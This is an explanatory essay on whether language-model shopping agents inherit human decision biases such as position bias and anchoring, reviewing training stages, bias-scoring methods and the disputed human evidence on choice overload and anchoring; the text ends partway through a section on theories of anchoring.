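# Do language model agents inherit human choice heuristics from their training data?

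## The question and the three explanations

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, most of it by people. Companies use these models to build agents, which are programs that shop, search or pick tools for a user. A choice heuristic is a simple rule for choosing that uses only part of the available information. A decision bias is a systematic shift in choices caused by something that should not affect them. In experiments, agents often choose in ways that psychologists have also reported in people. The order of a list changes what they pick, and an irrelevant number can too. The models may have learned these habits from human text, but the same behaviour could arise in at least two other ways.

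In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) told language models that they were shopping assistants and showed them two product cards, each with a name, price, star rating and description. The models had to recommend one by answering only "Left" or "Right". When the two products were identical and cost the same, all seven models in the main comparison nearly always recommended the first card. The researchers then raised the first product's price until the model chose it only half the time. This took a premium of about 1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, or $1.30 on $130 headphones, and 14% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Amazon's Nova Micro and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B still recommended the first product at least half the time when it cost 80% more.

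A person choosing between two identical listings also has to break the tie somehow, and loses nothing by taking the first. GPT-4o treats the first slot in roughly this way, as a tie-breaker that a price difference of about a dollar overrides. Nova Micro favours the first slot strongly enough that it would cost a user real money. Both are cases of position bias, in which a model's answer depends on where an item appears in the prompt. Position bias is called primacy when it favours items at the start and recency when it favours items at the end.

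### How a model turns a prompt into a choice

Training runs in stages, and the explanations differ on which stage matters. A convenient example is the model family in *Olmo 3*, for which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and intermediate versions from every stage. Pretraining comes first and is by far the longest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the correct token more probable. Olmo 3 models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens selected for mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the other on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text well but has had little training in answering requests.

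Fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant, usually in several steps. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes instruction tuning as training on instructions paired with example answers, which changes the model's weights. Preference tuning comes next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard version, in which people rank several answers to the same request and a second model learns to predict those rankings. The main model is then trained to score well with the second model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Some developers use another language model to rank the answers, which is cheaper, but the rankings may reflect that model's biases.

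The last step is reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a test. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states that such training "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". On that view, it can strengthen a bias that the model already shows occasionally but cannot create one.

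The distinction between base and fine-tuned models is not sharp. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and worked reasoning in the second stage of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for fine-tuning. A bias in a base model trained this way need not come from ordinary human writing.

When the trained model receives a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If "Left" has score *a* and "Right" has score *b*, and all other tokens are negligible, then

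P(Left) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

With scores of 2 and 1, "Left" has a probability of 73%. The software then draws a token. A setting called temperature, which divides the scores before they are converted to probabilities, controls how strongly the draw favours the higher-scoring token. At temperature 0.7, which Buecheler and colleagues used, the same scores give "Left" a probability of 81%. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so a 51 to 49 split produces "Left" every time. A model that always picks the first product may therefore give it only a slightly higher probability than the others, which is one reason to measure what it takes to overturn the choice as well as how often the model makes it.

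The scores depend on attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. Each token has a list of numbers called its vector. At each layer, the model derives a "query" from a token's vector and compares it with a "key" from every token it may draw on. The better the match, the more weight the model gives to that other token's information when it updates the first token's vector. The weights add up to one, so a larger weight on one token leaves less for the rest, and a prompt with fifty products divides the same total among more tokens than a prompt with two.

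Most current language models are decoder models, which also use a causal mask that lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In the two-card prompt, the model computes the vectors for the left card without information from the right card, but the vectors for the right card can already contain a comparison with the left. The model produces its answer from the final token, which can draw on both cards. Order is therefore part of the calculation, although the mask alone does not determine whether the first or the last item benefits.

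A model can also process only a limited number of tokens at once, and this limit is called its context window. Olmo 3's context window is about 65,000 tokens after its training on long documents. Text that does not fit has no effect on the answer.

### What makes it an agent

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines agents as systems that autonomously plan and act to accomplish complex goals, and lists perception, planning, memory and execution as their four capabilities. In practice, an agent is a language model run in a loop. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, built one for a web shop. At each step, the model receives the visible part of a page as simplified code, writes out its reasoning and a short memory note, and issues one of nine browser commands, such as a click or a scroll. Each new prompt includes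 its earlier notes. The run ends when a product is in the cart or after ten actions. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, used a shorter loop, in which the model receives a screenshot of eight products and calls an "add to cart" function.

The agent's purchase is still a string of tokens with probabilities, and the "Left" or "Right" question isolates its final step. In an agent loop, however, order includes the sequence in which the agent views products as well as their positions on the page. An agent that opens two product pages in turn reads the second with the first page's contents, and its own remarks on them, already in its history. A position effect can therefore come from the shop's layout, the viewing sequence, or something the model wrote earlier.

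### How researchers score a bias

To measure a bias, researchers give the model two versions of a question that differ only in a detail that should not affect the answer. They subtract the average response to the neutral version from the average response to the version with the biasing detail, and scale the difference to run from −1 to 1. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues built 30,000 such pairs, 1,000 for each of 30 biases.

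One of the 30 is anchoring, the pull of a previously seen number on a later numerical judgement. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, who reused the test, give an example. The model plays a quality manager at a semiconductor company who must decide what share of the testing equipment to devote to a new procedure. The neutral prompt asks which level to choose, from 0% to 100%. The other prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. For a bias that should raise the answer, the score for one pair is

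score = (answer with anchor − neutral answer) / (the larger of the two).

Suppose the model answers 40% to the neutral prompt and 60% after the mention of 74%. The score is (60 − 40) / 60, or 0.33. If the answer instead fell from 60% to 40%, the score would be −0.33. Malberg and colleagues calculate this score for each pair of answers, then average the scores.

The score measures a shift relative to the larger answer. A twenty-point rise from 80% to 100% therefore scores only 0.2, while a rise from 0% to 10% scores 1. Two models with equal scores may have moved by quite different amounts. Scores on single pairs are also very noisy. When Malberg and colleagues ran a random answerer through the benchmark, its scores averaged about zero, as expected. With the plus and minus signs removed, they averaged 0.54, more than for any of the 20 real models. One striking answer to one prompt is therefore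 poor evidence of a bias, and a shift in the same direction over many pairs is much better evidence.

When the model picks from a list, the score is simpler. It is the share of trials in which the model chooses the target option with the biasing element present, minus the share without it. For example, a model that always picks the first of two identical products chooses a given product in 100% of trials when it is listed first and 0% when it is listed second, so the score is 1. Pooling the two orders gives 50%, and Buecheler and colleagues warn against mistaking this for indifference.

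Neither formula contains any human data. A positive score means that the model moved in the direction expected of people, based on the psychological literature, whether or not any person has taken the same test.

### Three things "the model has the human bias" can mean

The weakest claim is that a model's outputs shift in the same direction as people's answers to the same question, and perhaps by a similar amount. Bias scores show the direction of the shift, but comparing its size requires a human comparison group on the same task, which most benchmarks lack. The direction can also differ from people's. Across the 20 models that Malberg and colleagues tested in 2024, most of the 30 biases had positive average scores, but two were strongly negative, including status-quo bias, where the models favoured change.

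A model inherits a bias if it has the bias because the human-written text it learned from shows that bias. This is a narrower claim than saying the model learned the bias from text. For example, writers of recommendation lists often put their best item at the top, so a model could reasonably learn from such lists that the first item is usually best, even if nobody in the data made a biased choice. Inheritance in the strict sense requires text in which people chose the first item, or shifted their estimates towards an irrelevant number, for no good reason.

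The strongest claim is that the model reaches its answer by the same process as a person. Psychologists often trace human heuristics to limited memory, time and attention. Cherep and colleagues argue that agents reproduce human-like heuristics without those constraints, so theories based on them cannot explain agents' behavior. They point to training data and reward signals instead. They seem right about the human constraints, but models have limits of a different kind, such as the causal mask and the context window. A model can also inherit a bias without sharing the process that produced it. For example, it may reproduce the effects of human forgetfulness found in written text without forgetting anything itself.

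### The three explanations

The first explanation is that models learn the biases from human text. The pretraining data contains many examples of people's choices and their reasons for them, and a model that predicts such text well will reproduce its patterns. If this is correct, the base model should already have the biases, and changing the pretraining text should change them.

The second explanation is that biases come from mechanical causes, namely attention, the causal mask and the difficulty of using a long context, which make a model treat items differently depending on their position and number. If so, a model with the same design but different training text should show much the same bias, including on material that no person ever had to choose from.

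The third possible explanation is fine-tuning. Example answers, raters' preferences and rewards for tasks whose answers are checked may create a tendency that the base model lacked, or strengthen a weak one. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning would test this explanation.

All three explanations could be true at once, even of a single bias. Malberg and colleagues think human biases probably enter models during training, through human-made data, human-written instructions and human feedback, a list that covers both the first explanation and the third. Itzhak and colleagues distinguish a latent bias, which they assume comes from pretraining, from the observed bias that appears in answers after fine-tuning. Their cross-tuning experiment fine-tunes two base models on each other's instruction data to test whether the observed biases depend more on the base model or on the instruction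 data. But their main pair of base models differ in architecture as well as in training text, so either of the first two explanations could account for a bias that depends on the base model.

All three explanations fit the shopping assistant that picks the first of two identical headphones. Its training text may contain people who did the same, the attention mask handles the two cards differently, and raters may have rewarded quick, confident answers that settled on the first adequate option. An anchoring score of 0.33 doesn't show which explanation is right either. Even if people given the same prompts produced exactly the same numbers, that would establish the claim about outputs without favoring any of the three explanations.

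## Choice overload in people: a disputed effect

Choice overload means choosing less often, or being less satisfied with the choice, because there are more options. Models can inherit it from people only if people have it, which is less certain than its fame suggests. In standard economic theory it should not happen, because a shopper who sees 18 extra jams can ignore them and be no worse off.

### The jam study and its companions

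The best-known evidence against the theory comes from a series of experiments that the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. In one, described in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010), they set up a tasting table at the entrance of an upscale grocery store and displayed either 6 or 24 exotic jams. Everyone who approached the table received a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. More shoppers approached the larger display, but only 3% of them bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

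In a second experiment, people chose from 6 or 30 exotic chocolates. Those with 30 found choosing more enjoyable, but also more difficult and frustrating, and they were less satisfied with the chocolate they picked (5.5 on a seven-point scale, against 6.3). When offered their payment at the end as either money or a box of chocolates, 48% of those with 6 options took the chocolates, compared with 12% of those with 30. In a third experiment, people wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from. The products were exotic because a shopper who already has a favourite jam can look for it and ignore the rest.

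The first attempts to repeat these results failed. Scheibehenne ran the jam study in an upscale German supermarket with 504 participants, about twice as many as in the original, and found no sign of overload. Greifeneder found no difference between small and large selections of exotic chocolates, and a version with jelly beans failed too. These experiments differed from the originals in small ways, including the country, but Scheibehenne and colleagues found no difference between Germany and the United States when they ran closely matched choice experiments in both.

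### Is the average effect zero?

Scheibehenne and colleagues then pooled all the experiments they could find, published or not. This gave them 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged 7 options and the large sets 34. They compared different outcomes using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. A positive *d* means the larger set had the worse outcome. The jam study had a *d* of 0.77 and the chocolate study 0.88.

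The mean effect across all 63 conditions was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, which is compatible with no average effect or a very small one in either direction. Individual results varied more than chance would explain, but removing the six highest and six lowest eliminated most of the excess variation and left a mean of 0.001.

Publication bias probably made the effect look stronger than it was. Other things being equal, effects in journal articles were 0.27 higher than in unpublished manuscripts, and later studies found less overload than earlier ones. Scheibehenne and colleagues call the bias slight, but 0.27 is large compared with the mean effect of 0.02.

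Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman objected in the same journal issue that the mean combines effects of opposite sign. In one of Chernev's experiments, people chose from 4 or 16 chocolates. The effect was 0.72 among people without clear prior preferences, which is strong overload, and −0.36 among those with clear preferences, for whom the larger set was better. The simple average of the two is 0.18, which describes neither group.

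Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2011) recalculated the mean effect in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*. They had originally left out conditions with prior preferences or time pressure, and added them at reviewers' request. Without these conditions, the mean effect was 0.04. It rose to 0.14 when they also dropped all their own experiments, but the confidence interval still included zero. They also pointed out that participants had no strong preferences or expertise in 58 of the 63 conditions, so most of the experiments should have found overload if unfamiliarity were enough to cause it.

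This is a good reply to the claim that overload reliably appears when people lack preferences, but a weaker one to the general objection, because prior preferences are only one factor that could change the effect's sign. In one experiment that Scheibehenne and colleagues review, people chose among 6 or 30 pencils. The effect was −0.12 when the descriptions covered one attribute and 0.81 when they covered six. In another, time pressure raised the effect from 0.08 to 1.21, although each of those figures comes from only 21 people.

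Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, organised such findings in a meta-analysis of 99 observations from 7,202 participants. They found that four factors make overload more likely:

- **Choice-set complexity:** the options are hard to compare, for example because none is clearly best.
- **Task difficulty:** the decision itself is harder, for example because time is short.
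- **Preference uncertainty:** people do not know what they want, or how to weigh one attribute against another.
- **Decision goal:** people want to get the choice over with as little effort as possible.

Once they took these factors into account, the overall effect of set size was significant.

The two meta-analyses conflict less than they appear to. An average effect near zero across the experiments researchers happened to run is compatible with overload in some conditions and a benefit from variety in others. But sorting studies by condition does not remove publication bias. If journals preferred experiments in which some factor triggered overload, that factor would look reliable for the same reason the original effect did. Large preregistered replications that vary the four factors would be more convincing than another meta-analysis of the same studies.

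The effect may also depend on which outcome is measured. Chernev and colleagues concluded that satisfaction, regret, deferral and switching to another option were interchangeable measures of overload. McShane and Böckenholt (2017), in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, used a statistical model that allows for several measurements from the same people, study or paper. They found that overload varied substantially across six outcome measures as well as the four factors. In a later thesis, Meurer pooled 112 observations from 13,156 participants in studies up to 2019 and found the largest effects on regret and on how complex people found the choice. Complexity is weak evidence of harm, since the people with 30 chocolates found choosing harder but also enjoyed it more.

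Evidence from shops is also mixed. Scheibehenne and colleagues cite cases in which sales rose after a retailer cut its range, but in many others sales fell or stayed the same. Long and colleagues (2024) studied overload in online recommender systems and, according to UCLA Anderson Review, advise retailers to be cautious about recommending more products, even though displaying them costs almost nothing.

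### Why the usual test is weak

Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2026), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, argue that there could be a good deal of overload even when the mean effect is near zero, because many experiments use the wrong benchmark. The usual test looks at how often people take the default, which in the jam study means buying nothing, and counts overload only if they take it more often from the large set than from the small one. But more people can find something they like in a larger set, so without overload the default should become less popular as the set grows.

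The jam study shows how much this matters. Of all the shoppers who passed the six-jam table, including those who didn't stop, 12% bought a jam. Suppose each shopper has the same probability *p* of liking any given jam enough to buy it, independently of the other jams. Then

1 − (1 − p)⁶ = 0.12, so p ≈ 0.02,

and with 24 jams the share of buyers should be

1 − (1 − p)²⁴ = 1 − 0.88⁴ ≈ 0.40.

Out of 100 shoppers, 40 should buy. If overload drives half of them away, the remaining 20 are still more than the 12 who bought from the small table. The larger selection would therefore sell more jam, and the usual test would detect no overload. Sales would fall below 12 only if overload put off more than 28 (70%) of the 40 willing buyers.

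Independence is a strong assumption, as Dean and colleagues admit. If every shopper either likes all the jams or wants none of them, adding 18 jams creates no new buyers, so the expected share stays at 12% and the usual test is correct. Real tastes lie between these two cases, so the 40% shows how wrong the test could be and is not an estimate of what should have happened in the store.

A second problem is that some options are much better than others. Dean and colleagues imagine 23 kinds of gooseberry jam, which 10% of people like, and one strawberry jam, which everyone likes. Without overload, everyone buys from the full set of 24. A random set of six leaves out strawberry three times in four, and then only 10% of people buy from it. In that case, the test would detect overload only if it stopped more than 90% of buyers in the large set.

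Their remedy is to measure many small sets instead of one. Let *X* be the full set and *P*(default from *A*) the share of people who take the default from a smaller set *A*. If nobody suffers from overload, then

P(default from X) ≤ the lowest P(default from A) over all the smaller sets.

They call the right-hand side the Min bound. In the jam example, the lowest rate is zero, because one small set includes strawberry and nobody offered that set takes the default. Anyone who leaves the full table without jam therefore counts as evidence of overload.

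Even this test can miss overload when people's tastes differ. Suppose that 20% of people choose a product over the default when any one of three products is offered alone, and 40% do when any two are offered. No one can like more than one of the products, since any overlap would have kept the second figure below 40%. There are therefore three separate groups of 20%, and at least 60% of people should choose something when all three products are available. If only 45% do, the Min bound misses the problem because 45% is more than 40%. Dean and colleagues' stricter test catches it by checking whether any mixture of people with fixed rankings of the options, which economists call a random utility model, could have produced all the observed default rates together.

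Almost no existing experiment can be used for these tests. Dean and colleagues found 32 studies that measured overload by how often people took a default. Twenty used only one small set. The other twelve used several small sets, but they collected too few choices from each and compared only the average across those sets with the large set.

So they ran a new experiment in which the options were twelve sums of numbers written out in words, plus a default. Participants chose from small sets, which contained the default and one or two of the sums, and from the full set of twelve. On average they took the default more often from the small sets than from the full one, so an ordinary comparison of averages would have shown no overload. Only 15 of the 78 small sets had a significantly lower default rate than the full set, so a researcher who picked one small set at random would have had about a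 one in five chance of picking one of those. The Min test detected overload even after a conservative correction for making 78 comparisons. The stricter test also showed that people took the default too often from sets with two sums, given their choices from sets with one, so something like overload may start with very few options.

Dean and colleagues chose this task because they expected it to cause overload, so their result is weak evidence of how common the effect is in shops. The result also depends on which model of choice is the benchmark. They found no excess of default choices relative to a more permissive model, in which people first rule out some options by one criterion and then choose among the rest by another. They also applied their method to an earlier experiment by Aguiar and colleagues, in which people chose from every subset of six lotteries. They found no overload there,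 possibly because the default was obviously worse than the lotteries.

The argument does change how to read the null results. If 12% of people buy from a small set and 12% from a large one, overload may be absent, or it may be cancelling out the benefit of variety. The usual design cannot separate these cases. The same reasoning probably applies to satisfaction, since the best of 24 jams should suit a person at least as well as the best of 6.

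### Benefits, costs and an inverted U

Many researchers think satisfaction rises and then falls as the number of options grows, forming an upside-down U. The usual explanation is that each added option improves the chance of a good match by less than the one before, while the work of comparing options keeps growing. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, argue that this curve could explain why experiments disagree, because nearly all of them compare only two set sizes.

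Suppose, for example, that each doubling of the number of options adds 10 points of benefit, and examining each option subtracts 1 point. Going from 6 options to 24 is two doublings, so it adds 20 points and subtracts 18, leaving people slightly better off. If the products are unfamiliar and examining each one subtracts 2 points, the same change subtracts 36 points and leaves people much worse off. The best number of options falls from about 14 to about 7. Two laboratories could therefore both compare 6 options with 24 and get opposite results, even though the same kind of curve describes both.

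Zhang and Xu used mathematical analysis and simulations to find what pattern of disagreement different curves would produce. They conclude that the published results fit an inverted U whose peak moves between studies, and that a curve that only rises would be unlikely to produce them. If they are right, the effect is real and its average is not very informative. A moving peak would also explain why Scheibehenne and colleagues found no inverted U when they plotted all 63 effects against the size of the large set, with the fitted curve accounting for only 2% of the variance. But Zhang and Xu inferred this from the pattern of results in a literature with known publication bias. Experiments that give people the same choice problem at many set sizes would test it directly.

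Madadi Asl, Hajian and colleagues (2024), in *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice*, tried to do this and proposed a more exact mechanism. In their model, satisfaction depends on how far a person's preferences are from indifference. They turn a person's ratings of *N* options into probabilities *p* of choosing each one, and define

effective information = log₂ N − H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p.

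*H* is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a person is indifferent among four options, each has a probability of 1/4, *H* is 2 bits and effective information is 0. Ratings of 7, 6, 5 and 5 give probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so *H* is 1.75 bits and effective information is 0.25 bits. Effective information reaches its maximum of 2 bits when the person is certain of one option. This maximum rises with the number of options, which is the benefit of variety. But because attention is limited, people stop examining options beyond some number and are indifferent among the rest, so effective information falls.

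The model is clear, but it partly assumes what it sets out to explain, because the number at which people stop examining options determines where the curve turns. Madadi Asl and colleagues report that its predictions closely matched an experiment in which 240 students rated 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24 mugs. Each student saw only one set size, and the groups differed in age. In the 4-mug group, 72.5% were aged 18 to 23, compared with 22.5% in the 24-mug group. The purchase was imaginary, and the experiment measured satisfaction by whether students agreed that they would have bought their top-ranked mug, which seems closer to confidence in a ranking than to pleasure in a purchase.

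### What would count as overload in a model

To show choice overload in the sense of these experiments, a model would have to respond to a longer list by deferring the decision more often, taking a default such as "buy nothing" more often, or reporting less satisfaction with what it picked. Many tests of models can't detect the first two. The shopping assistants in Buecheler and colleagues' study could answer only "Left" or "Right", so they couldn't decline. An agent that runs out of steps before it buys anything, as can happen under the ten-action limit in Cherep and colleagues' web shop, may have been slow rather than deferring the decision.

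Reported satisfaction is easy to collect from a model but hard to interpret. A model trained on many articles about the jam study could give a long list a lower rating because those articles would lead a reader to expect one. Default choices are better evidence. A researcher can run the same model many times on every small set, which is harder to do with shoppers, and this produces the data that Dean and colleagues' tests need.

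Scheibehenne and colleagues note that a person who walks away from a large selection may have good reason to wait, since the selection suggests that good options will still be there later. Likewise, an agent that finds 50 suitable laptops may be right to defer the choice and ask its user about screen size. To demonstrate choice overload, a researcher would have to show that the longer list made the agent defer when choosing would have served the user better.

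Making more errors is different from deferring or taking a default more often. Suppose an agent must buy the cheapest laptop that meets a specification. It buys a laptop in every trial and never defers or takes a default, but it chooses correctly in 95% of trials with 5 laptops and only 60% with 50. Models' accuracy often falls this way when there are many candidates. The jam study could not have measured such a decline, because no jam was the correct answer. Of Iyengar and Lepper's experiments, the one on essays comes closest, but it measured how well people wrote after choosing a topic, not whether they had chosen the right one.

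## Anchoring and order effects in people: what holds up

Anchoring is much better established than choice overload. When people compare an unknown quantity with a given number and then estimate the quantity, their estimates usually move towards that number, and the effect is large. The evidence for anchoring is mixed when people pay with real money, and weak when they see a number without having to think about it. Order effects are also real, but whether earlier or later items have an advantage depends on the task, such as remembering items, judging a person or choosing an option.

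### The wheel experiment and the anchoring index

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the wheel's number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

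In the standard procedure, people compare a quantity with an anchor and then estimate it. The results are hard to compare across questions because a shift of 20 percentage points and a shift of 20 miles have no common scale. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, solved this with a calibration group, which estimates each quantity without seeing an anchor. They set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of the group's estimates and the high anchor at the 85th, so that on every question both anchors are equally extreme relative to the estimates of people like the participants.

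Their anchoring index is

index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

For the wheel experiment, this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

Unlike the index, the score in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark for language models does not account for how far the anchor is from the neutral answer. In the semiconductor example, the answer rose from 40% to 60% after the prompt mentioned 74%, and the score was 0.33. If the neutral answer is the starting point, an index for this single anchor would be (60 − 40) / (74 − 40), or 0.59. If the anchor had been 95%, the same rise would have given an index of 0.36, but the score would still have been 0.33. Claiming that a model is "as anchored as people" therefore requires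 using the same measure for both.

### Where anchoring replicates

The most convincing evidence comes from a project in which many laboratories ran the same experiments. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested 13 psychological effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, 11 of them from outside the United States. The anchoring questions were about the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born per day in the United States. Anchoring was among the ten effects that replicated consistently. Across the 13 effects as a whole, results differed little between online and laboratory samples, or between samples from the United States and those from abroad.

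Participants in the original study first judged whether the quantity was greater or less than the anchor. Klein and colleagues left out this question and gave the anchor as information before asking for the estimate. People may reasonably take a number given this way as a hint, so the result shows that the anchor reliably influences estimates, but not that people were wrong to use it.

*The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) contains 88,914 individual estimates by 21,359 people from 96 studies, some of them unpublished. Anchoring effects did not differ between preregistered studies and others. They also did not differ between published and unpublished studies, whereas choice overload effects did. The dataset has less evidence on anchoring when mistakes are costly. Only 694 participants were paid for accurate estimates, and another 432 gave estimates tied to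 prices they would pay or accept. Together they make up about 5% of the sample.

The newest meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect, measured as Hedges' *g* (Cohen's *d* with a small correction for sample size), is 0.825, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. It remains large after corrections for publication bias. If estimates in both groups are normally distributed, an effect this size means the average person in the high-anchor group gives a higher estimate than about 80% of the low-anchor group. The corresponding mean effect for choice overload was 0.02.

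Results vary widely around the average, and about 94% of that variation reflects something other than sampling error. Effects are smaller, and may disappear, when the anchor is a random number or measures a different quantity from the one being estimated, and when people receive incentives or training against the bias. The most famous anchoring experiment used a visibly random number from a wheel of fortune, a type of anchor that has less effect on average.

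Expertise does not seem to protect people from anchoring. *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter, describes a study in which the sentence a prosecutor demanded influenced trial judges with more than 15 years' experience on average. A judge could defend this, because the demand may reflect something about the case. *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect* reviews a later experiment in which legal professionals were swayed by demands set by a throw of dice, a result that is harder to defend.

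Researchers have had less success identifying who is most susceptible to anchoring. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 estimates and found that a person's susceptibility on one question was a poor guide to their susceptibility on another. There is currently no evidence that susceptibility is a stable trait, which casts doubt on reports that intelligence or personality predicts it. Anchoring is well established as a difference between groups shown different anchors, but individuals may not differ consistently in how prone they are to it.

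### Do anchors change what people pay?

The most a person would pay for a box of chocolates depends on their preferences, unlike their estimate of a mountain's height, which concerns a fact. If an arbitrary number can change the most they would pay, that is a problem for economists, who usually assume that people have fairly stable preferences.

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported anchoring effects in five experiments in 2003. In one version of their procedure, people write down the last two digits of their social security number, say whether they would pay that many dollars for an item, and then state the most they would pay. In another experiment, participants said how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those who first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for more than those who first considered an offer of 10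 cents.

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the experiment with sounds. Asking prices were 29% higher after the 50-cent anchor than after the 10-cent one, about half the original effect. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.253), and they treated the result as a failure to replicate.

Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, objected that the new experiment was too imprecise to support that conclusion. The standardised effect was 0.94 in the original and 0.26 in the replication, but the replication's confidence interval included zero and extended up to 0.64, a fairly large effect. Part of the problem was that nearly half of the asking prices were 10 cents or less. Someone whose price doubled from 3 to 6 cents might round both to 5, and a price near zero has little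 room to fall. The length of the sound also had a smaller effect in cents than in the original experiment, and relative to that effect, the anchor's effect was about the same in both experiments.

Simonsohn and colleagues also checked whether selective reporting could explain the original results. Researchers who try many analyses until one works tend to produce *p*-values just under 0.05. Of the *p*-values from the five original experiments, four were below 0.01 and the other was below 0.02. This makes a false positive unlikely, but these values do not measure how large the effect is in other settings.

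Later evidence is mixed. Simonsohn and colleagues mention a successful replication of the social security experiment with real purchases. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* compared imaginary purchases with a procedure that gives people a financial reason to state their true valuation. Irrelevant anchors substantially affected only the imaginary purchases.

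The broader evidence on incentives is also unclear. The meta-analysis links them to smaller anchoring effects, but its preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also reports a preregistered study of 1,968 people in which incentives did not reduce the effect. Anchors can probably affect the prices people state, but it is uncertain how much of the effect remains when people spend their own money. Experiments on models usually resemble the imaginary purchases, since the model has no money to lose.

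### Numbers that people merely see

The experiments above required people to consider the anchor, but Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported in 2008 that a number can sway estimates even when people aren't asked to consider it. In one of their studies, participants saw a picture of a football player and judged how likely he was to tackle the opposing quarterback. They gave higher estimates when his jersey number was 94 than when it was 54. Psychologists call this incidental anchoring, and it would mean that almost any number in view could distort a judgement.

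Larger studies have not found this effect. *Many Labs 2*, a replication project with 15,305 participants overall, repeated another of Critcher and Gilovich's experiments, in which people estimated a product's sales. The original effect size was 0.30, and the replication's was 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.09, according to FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in a database of replications.

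Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, ran three more studies on the earlier claim that people would pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. They found no significant incidental effect, although the standard procedure produced robust anchoring. They concluded that a number affects people only if they think about it explicitly.

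By contrast, 73% of the published studies reanalyzed in Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) had reported a significant result. The reanalysis estimated that only 6% of such tests should have been significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance if there were no effect. An earlier meta-analysis had found an effect of 0.40 even after correcting for publication bias, ten times the figure from *Many Labs 2*.

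That failure is a reason to be cautious about bias-corrected averages in general, including the 0.825 for anchoring as a whole. But the evidence for standard anchoring does not depend on the correction, because the effect also appeared in Klein and colleagues' large replication and in the unpublished studies that Röseler and colleagues collected. One result on incidental anchoring may also hold up. Among 1,477 classic cars sold at auction, the price of one car had a small effect, about 0.2, on the price of the next. Bidders had presumably been paying attention to the earlier sale, though, so its price was less incidental than a number on a jersey.

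In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) found that an irrelevant slot-machine number at the start of a prompt shifted models' answers to questions from Röseler and colleagues' dataset. Evidence of anchoring in people is weakest for roughly this kind of number.

### Why anchors pull estimates

Psychologists have no generally accepted theory of anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor, adjust towards a more plausible value, and stop too soon, which they called insufficient adjustment. For example, someone who thinks any figure between 25% and 45% is plausible for the share of African countries in the United Nations would stop at 25% when adjusting up from 10%, and at 45% when adjusting down from 65%.

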